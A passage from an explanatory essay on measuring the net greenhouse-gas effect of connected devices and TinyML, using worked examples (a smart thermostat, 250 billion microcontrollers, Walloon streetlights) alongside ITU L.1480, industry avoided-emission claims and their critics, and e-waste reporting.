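If the maker closes the app after a year and the owner throws the thermostat away, the device has caused 7.6 kg of emissions against 2,000 kg from heating, and the break-even saving doubles to 0.38%. A shorter life matters more for a battery-powered sensor, because manufacture causes nearly all its emissions. Halving the sensor's life almost doubles the saving it needs each year to break even.

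#### The credit

If the thermostat avoids 200 kg of emissions, its maker, the company that runs the app, the mobile network and the gas supplier could each claim all of it, and their reports would add up to 800 kg. One remedy is to divide the credit in proportion to what each company's part costs. The ITU advises against dividing it numerically and prefers a description of what each company contributed. That avoids an arbitrary split, but then nobody can add up the companies' claims to get a total.

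#### The product or the decision

Pirson, Golard and Bol (2023), in *Evaluating the (ir)relevance of IoT solutions with respect to environmental limits*, distinguish two kinds of life-cycle assessment. An attributional assessment estimates the burdens that belong to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates what changes because of a decision.

The difference matters when a city decides whether to fund a subsidy. Suppose it subsidises 100,000 of these thermostats, each of which avoids 200 kg, and 40,000 of the households would have bought one anyway. An attributional count gives 20,000 tonnes avoided and 1,800 tonnes caused, a net saving of 18,200 tonnes. That figure is correct, but the subsidy changed only 60,000 purchases, so the city should base its decision on the net effect of those, a saving of 10,920 tonnes.

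### The ITU's standard

The ITU's method for such calculations is Recommendation L.1480. It took effect in 2022, and the ITU approved a revised version in July 2025. AIOTI's *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), a guide from a European industry alliance for connected devices, explains its terms. They correspond closely to the parts of the net formula:

| Term in L.1480 | Meaning | Thermostat example |
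|---|---|---|
| First-order effect | Emissions from making, running and disposing of the technology | 18 kg |
| Second-order effect | Changes in emissions caused by using it | Less gas burned |
| Higher-order effect | Changes in consumption and lifestyle, including rebound | Warmer rooms, a flight paid for by lower bills |

The analyst sets a goal, defines the scope, collects data and calculates, interprets the result, reports it, and submits it to a critical review. The most useful part of the scoping is a consequence tree, a diagram that branches from the use of the technology into its consequences. Orange's *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts, including the rebound effect* gives the example of remote work, where less commuting is a second-order effect and working from a second home is a higher-order one. To draw the tree, the analyst has to list effects like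 working from a second home before deciding whether to quantify them.

The standard's requirements depend on the chosen depth of assessment. Tier 1 requires the analyst to assess rebound and other higher-order effects, with numbers if the data are good enough and in words if not. Tier 2 requires the analyst only to identify them. In Tier 3, identifying them is only a recommendation, and the standard does not class Tier 3 assessments as rigorous. AIOTI's assessments of sensors that monitor bolts in wind turbines and of automated inspection in factories both use Tier 3. A company can therefore follow L.1480 correctly and still publish a figure that excludes rebound, so it is worth checking which tier was used.

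Four companies that sell the technology under assessment helped to write the method. ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025) lists Orange, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, along with China, as the supporting members for the revision. The companies' engineers know the systems well, and the method is stricter than what most of the industry used before, but the companies also gain from large estimates of avoided emissions.

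ETSI's *Simplified Method for including Uncertainty and Sensitivity Aspects in Calculations* (2025), a standard from the European telecoms standards body, uses essentially the same net formula with the sign reversed, so a positive number means avoided emissions. One example replaces a business trip within Germany, 356 km each way, with a ten-hour video meeting in 2030. The trip would cause 69.8 kg of emissions and the video meeting 0.5 kg. An assumed rebound of 30% cancels 20.8 kg of the saving, which leaves 48.5 kg avoided.

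ETSI then assigns a range to every input and calculates how much each adds to the uncertainty of the result. The total uncertainty is about 20 kg either way. The distance the traveller would have driven or ridden accounts for 61% of it, and the footprint of the computers for about 4%. These percentages are only illustrative because the ranges are assumptions, but they agree with the thermostat example, where the least reliable number was also the estimate of what would have happened without the device.

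### Industry claims and their critics

The best-known estimate of avoided emissions comes from *SMARTer2030*, a 2015 report by the industry group GeSI and the consultancy Accenture Strategy. It estimates that digital technology could avoid up to 20% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. The figure covers connected devices but also video calls, route planning and much else. In *Digital action = Climate action* (2021), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE repeated the figure without the words "up to", as a potential to save 20% of global CO2 emissions.

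Estimates of this kind multiply several factors, so errors in those factors multiply too. For smart heating, an analyst might multiply the number of homes that adopt it by the heating emissions of each home and by the percentage saved. If each of the three factors is 30% too high, the result is about 2.2 times the correct value (1.3³), even though no single assumption looks outrageous.

Rasoldier, Combaz and colleagues examined such studies in *How realistic are claims about the benefits of using digital technologies* (2022). Most did not give enough detail about their scenarios or explain why they chose their baseline, which can make the benefits look larger than they are. They also rarely discussed how the technology would fit into a realistic plan for meeting climate targets. A 10% saving in a sector that must cut its emissions by 90% may be welcome, but it can also delay a larger change.

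Bieser, Hintemann and colleagues compared ten years of research in *A review of assessments of the greenhouse gas footprint and abatement potential* (2023). They found that digital technology causes between 1.5 and 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Estimates of the emissions it avoids were less robust, because researchers knew too little about how the applications work in real life and about economy-wide rebound. They concluded that existing studies are not a reliable basis for estimating actual reductions.

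The review shows that nobody has measured the savings well enough to add them up, which does not mean they are small. Bieser and colleagues cite some studies in which digital technology reduces energy use or emissions and others that find the opposite. France Stratégie, a French government think tank, reviewed research on smart homes, smart grids, remote work and carpooling. It judged the potential savings to be modest compared with the current emissions of their sectors, and largely hypothetical. Rebound in carpooling can be large. The ITU focus group mentioned earlier cites a simulation of ridesharing in Paris in which people switched from public transport to cars or travelled further, which cancelled at least 68% of the expected reduction in CO2.

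Telecoms companies turn their claims into an enablement factor:

enablement factor = emissions that customers avoid ÷ the company's own emissions

For 2020, Swisscom reported a factor of 2.9, BT 3.1, AT&T 5.4, Deutsche Telekom 7.1 and NTT 10.5. These companies sell similar services, so the more than threefold difference is probably due more to their methods than to their customers.

Bieser and colleagues object most to how the companies choose which services to count. The companies include services that are likely to reduce emissions and leave out those that may raise them, such as sensors that help a farmer keep more livestock. Suppose a company causes 100 tonnes of emissions, some of its services avoid 500 tonnes, and others add 300. It would report a factor of 5, but the net reduction would be 500 − 300 − 100 = 100 tonnes.

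Better accounting for each service does not solve this problem. Telefónica's *Avoided emissions* (2025) sets out first-, second- and higher-order effects for services such as remote work and public transport apps, but it presents these services as solutions "with positive net carbon impact". The total from such a list cannot show whether the company as a whole reduces emissions, even if every calculation is right.

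Savings can also overlap. Suppose a home's heating emits 2,000 kg a year, and insulation alone would cut that by 20% and a thermostat alone by 10%. Assessed separately, they save 400 + 200 = 600 kg a year. Together they save only 560 kg, because the thermostat controls a heating load that the insulation has already reduced. The 40 kg error is small, but it grows with each additional measure that acts on the same emissions.

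### The case of 250 billion microcontrollers

*Is TinyML Sustainable?* makes the most direct attempt to calculate the net effect of embedded AI. Prakash and colleagues imagined that all of the world's roughly 250 billion microcontrollers were TinyML devices that last three years. They assigned each one the footprint of their most carbon-intensive design, an image-recognition device, using the highest published footprint for every component. The total is 1,765 Mt, or about 7 kg per device.

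To estimate the benefits, they assumed that the devices would cut emissions from homes by 20%, which would avoid 1,181 Mt over three years. That leaves 584 Mt to offset. All other sectors emit about 95,000 Mt in three years, so they would have to cut their emissions by about 0.6% (584 ÷ 95,000).

This target looks easy to reach, but it contains no rebound. If people's responses cancel half of every saving, homes avoid only 590 Mt, and 1,175 Mt remains. Each percent that engineers expect to save in other sectors also delivers only half a percent. The required saving becomes

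(1,765 − 0.5 × 1,181) ÷ (0.5 × 95,000) = 2.5%

A 50% rebound therefore roughly quadruples the target instead of doubling it, because it reduces savings in homes as well as elsewhere.

A shorter life has a larger effect. Prakash and colleagues calculate that devices lasting only one year would need savings of 4.1% in other sectors, since factories would have to replace all 250 billion every year. (The rounded inputs here give 4.3%.) With a one-year life and a 50% rebound, the required savings rise to about 10%. With a ten-year life, the assumed savings in homes would cover the whole footprint, even after a 50% rebound. This assumes the devices don't need several sets of batteries, which Prakash and colleagues note would raise their footprint.

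The 20% saving in homes is the weakest number. It comes from studies of controls in particular buildings, and applying it to every home in the world assumes that they could all save as much. If homes saved 2%, which is closer to the results of thermostat trials, other sectors would have to save about 1.7% before any rebound. That target is still low, but it is nearly three times the published one.

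Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they compared TinyML with doing nothing. People can also save energy by changing their habits or turning things off by hand, and a simple timer can do part of what a learning thermostat does. Comparing the device with doing nothing therefore credits it with savings that a cheaper measure could have achieved. This is reasonable for finding out whether the devices could offset their own emissions, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to build them.

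The net effect also depends on whether devices are used where they can save energy. The footprint averages 7 kg per device across all 250 billion, so the average device has to avoid that much in three years to offset it. If only one in ten controls anything that can save energy, each of those has to avoid 71 kg, or 141 kg at a rebound of 50%. The thermostat above could do this if it cut heating by 2.4%, but a sensor that dims a single LED bulb could not.

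A combined total can hide many harmful devices behind a few useful ones. Suppose two billion homes reach the 20% saving with ten devices each. Those 20 billion devices cause 141 Mt and avoid 1,181 Mt, a net reduction of 1,040 Mt. The other 230 billion cause 1,624 Mt. If some of them avoid enough emissions in factories and on farms, the total still breaks even, but that doesn't justify the rest, because the same savings would be possible with fewer toys.

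Prakash and colleagues describe 250 billion devices as a conservative overestimate, which is true for the harm. At 7 kg each, the 24 billion connected devices now in use would account for about 170 Mt, which a 3% saving in homes over three years would offset. But the assumed benefits do not depend on the number of devices, so the scenario cannot be used to estimate the benefit of adding another billion. The first sensors probably go where savings are largest, such as big heating systems, so later ones would save less.

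### Smart streetlights in Wallonia

Pirson, Golard and Bol studied a commercial system that dims streetlights remotely and reports faults, so that technicians can replace lamps before they fail. Each lamp has a node, a small device with a radio, and one gateway connects about a hundred nodes to the mobile network. The system does not detect cars or pedestrians. The company that sells the system provided most of the data.

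A network of 108 nodes and one gateway, which controls the lamps along about 3 km of road, causes 1,643 kg CO2e over ten years, or 15 kg per lamp. About 80% comes from electricity, because the nodes draw power day and night while the lamps are on only after dark. Sending data adds less than 0.1%.

Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, has more than 600,000 streetlights, which used at least 130 GWh in 2019, or about 217 kWh per lamp. A node typically draws 0.6 watts, or 5.3 kWh a year. Published dimming schemes save 15 to 40% of a lamp's electricity. The region already plans to replace its old lamps with LEDs by 2030. For illustration, the figures in the table are calculated with LED lamps using 60% less electricity than the old ones.

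| kWh per lamp per year | Before LED replacement | After LED replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp without dimming | 217 | 87 |
| Saved by dimming (15–40%) | 33 to 87 | 13 to 35 |
| Net saving with a typical node (0.6 W) | 27 to 81 | 8 to 29 |
| Net saving with the highest node power (1.92 W) | 16 to 70 | −4 to 18 |

Before the lamps are replaced with LEDs, a typical node uses between 6 and 16% of the electricity that dimming saves. Afterwards, the same node uses between 15 and 40%, because dimming saves less. The nodes that draw the most power can use more than they save. The net effect therefore depends on whether the nodes or the LEDs are installed first. A city that installs the nodes first can report a large saving, but the LEDs would have delivered most of it anyway.

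A more efficient node would reduce emissions, but Pirson and colleagues found that the manufacturer has little reason to design one. They estimate that electricity causes most of the system's emissions, while manufacturing accounts for more than 80% of the cost of making and powering it. A more efficient node would cost the manufacturer more to make, and the network operator, who pays for the electricity, hardly notices half a watt next to a lamp that uses 80 to 120 watts.

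The obvious alternative to dimming streetlights is to turn them off for part of the night, as several Walloon municipalities did when energy prices rose in late 2022. Turning the old lamps off for 40% of the night saves about 40% of their electricity, as much as the best published dimming schemes, and needs few new electronics. It can also make streets less safe, so dimming is preferable in some places. But where a municipality would otherwise turn the lights off, installing dimmers and leaving the lights on all night may save no electricity. The company that makes the nodes says dimming can save up to 60%, which would be more than turning the lamps off for 40% of the night, but none of the published schemes saves that much.

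### Working back from a carbon budget

Even a correct net saving does not show whether the saving is enough. Pirson and colleagues describe a related trap in measuring impact per product. If a factory has fixed emissions β and each product adds α, then making t products causes

total = αt + β, and the impact per product is α + β ÷ t

Suppose fixed emissions (β) are 1,000 tonnes and each product adds 5 kg (α). Making 100,000 products emits 1,500 tonnes, or 15 kg each. Making a million emits 6,000 tonnes, or 6 kg each. Emissions per product are 60% lower, although total emissions have quadrupled.

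They therefore recommend backcasting. This method starts from a future that people want, such as one that meets a climate target, and works backwards to find out which measures could lead there, whereas forecasting projects current trends forward. Backcasting suits warming particularly well because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, so total emissions over the years have to stay within a carbon budget.

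Walloon streetlights caused about 25,000 tonnes of CO2e in 2019. As an illustration, assume an emissions budget of 250,000 tonnes for the next 30 years. If nothing changed, the streetlights would use it up in ten years. An immediate 40% cut would make it last almost 17 years. An 80% cut after ten years would come too late, because the budget would already be gone. A steady decline to zero over 20 years would use exactly 250,000 tonnes. A device that takes ten years to install on every lamp can therefore do less for the climate than a cruder measure that takes effect immediately.

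Pirson and colleagues compared several paths to 2050 with a budget based on the Paris Agreement's target of 1.5°C:

- **LED lamps everywhere by 2030** reduce emissions but come nowhere near the target.
- **Switching off for 40% of the night from 2022** cuts emissions quickly but also misses the target in the long run.
- **Remote dimming, ignoring the devices' own emissions,** comes close to exceeding the budget around 2050. This path assumes a massive installation from 2020, which the researchers consider clearly optimistic.
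- **Remote dimming, including the devices' own emissions,** does worse.
- **Remote dimming with rebound and other indirect effects** is a sketch of what a complete study could include, such as additional streetlights and more complex sensors that save more electricity.

Pirson and colleagues call these results conceptual and warn against drawing final conclusions about smart lighting from them. Operators and municipalities had not supplied the figures for a full calculation, so the researchers built the scenarios from public reports and other studies. The comparison also covers only emissions from electricity, not technicians' journeys, and most of the scenarios leave out the expected shift to cleaner electricity. That shift could change the ranking because it would reduce both the lamps' emissions and the emissions saved by dimming them.

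The comparison is more convincing as a filter, because it can rule out measures that are far too small or too slow even when the data are poor. It also allows combinations that a product assessment would never include, such as LEDs everywhere, a switch-off on empty roads and dimming only where people need some light. Its main difficulty is political, since somebody has to decide how much of the world's remaining budget should go to Wallonia and how much of Wallonia's share should go to streetlights. In its climate plan, the region asked the sector that includes public lighting to cut emissions by 63% between 2005 and 2030, but by 2019 they had fallen by only about 11%.

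Pirson and colleagues go further and argue against judging connected devices by a net balance. They say that in practice such a balance compares a device's footprint with its most obvious benefit and leaves out rebound, induction and obsolescence, which are harder to estimate. The net formula avoids part of this problem by including a separate term for rebound, R. But an analyst who doesn't know R can still set it to zero, and the result will look just as precise.

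### Reporting waste and toxicity alongside carbon

Avoided carbon emissions can offset other carbon emissions, but not e-waste or the lead dust that recycling workers breathe. Carbon, e-waste and lead exposure each need a separate calculation with its own baseline.

Suppose 20 million homes each have an ordinary thermostat that weighs 150 grams and lasts 15 years. Its smart replacement weighs 200 grams, lasts five years and cuts heating by 2%. Over 15 years, each home uses three smart thermostats, which cause 54 kg of CO2e emissions and avoid 600 kg. Emissions therefore fall by 546 kg per home, or 10.9 Mt in total. E-waste rises from 150 to 600 grams per home, or by 9,000 tonnes in total.

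An analyst could combine emissions and e-waste into a single score by giving e-waste a weight in CO2e. The smart thermostat would then show a net benefit unless a kilogram of e-waste counted for more than about 1,200 kg of CO2e. Many people would accept that trade, but it is a value judgement, and a single score hides it. The score also hides that the people who benefit from the lower emissions may not be the ones who live near the waste.

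In the streetlight study, electricity dominates the system's effect on the climate, but manufacturing causes at least half of its effect on soil ecosystems, acidification, some kinds of human toxicity and mineral depletion. A cleaner grid would therefore solve most of the climate problem but much less of the others. The disposal figures are probably too low. Pirson and colleagues had to assume that the electronics go to an incinerator and the plastic to a landfill, because even the company did not know what happens to its old nodes.

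How large the footprint looks also depends on what it is compared with. The network's 1,643 kg is about a fifth of what an average person caused in 2010, but about two to three times what one person could emit each year without exceeding the planet's limits, which the study estimates at 522 to 985 kg. For minerals, switching from the first comparison to the second raises the result from 31% to 63% of one person's yearly share.

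L.1480 covers only greenhouse gases, although AIOTI notes that the same steps could in principle identify other effects. Bélorgey, Fournier and Labidurie Omnes applied the method to solar panels in *Application of International Telecommunication Union Recommendation L.1480* and suggested adding biodiversity, metals, water, waste and pollution. The ITU later approved a related recommendation, L.1520, in March 2026. According to CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals*, L.1520 includes measures other than emissions but does not require anyone to use them.

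A useful report on a connected device would give its net CO2e as a range, alongside the baseline, lifetime and assumed rebound. It would separately list e-waste (in kilograms and number of devices), batteries, scarce metals and toxic substances, each compared with what the device replaces. It would keep an empty row for any item nobody has data on, because readers may take a missing row for zero.
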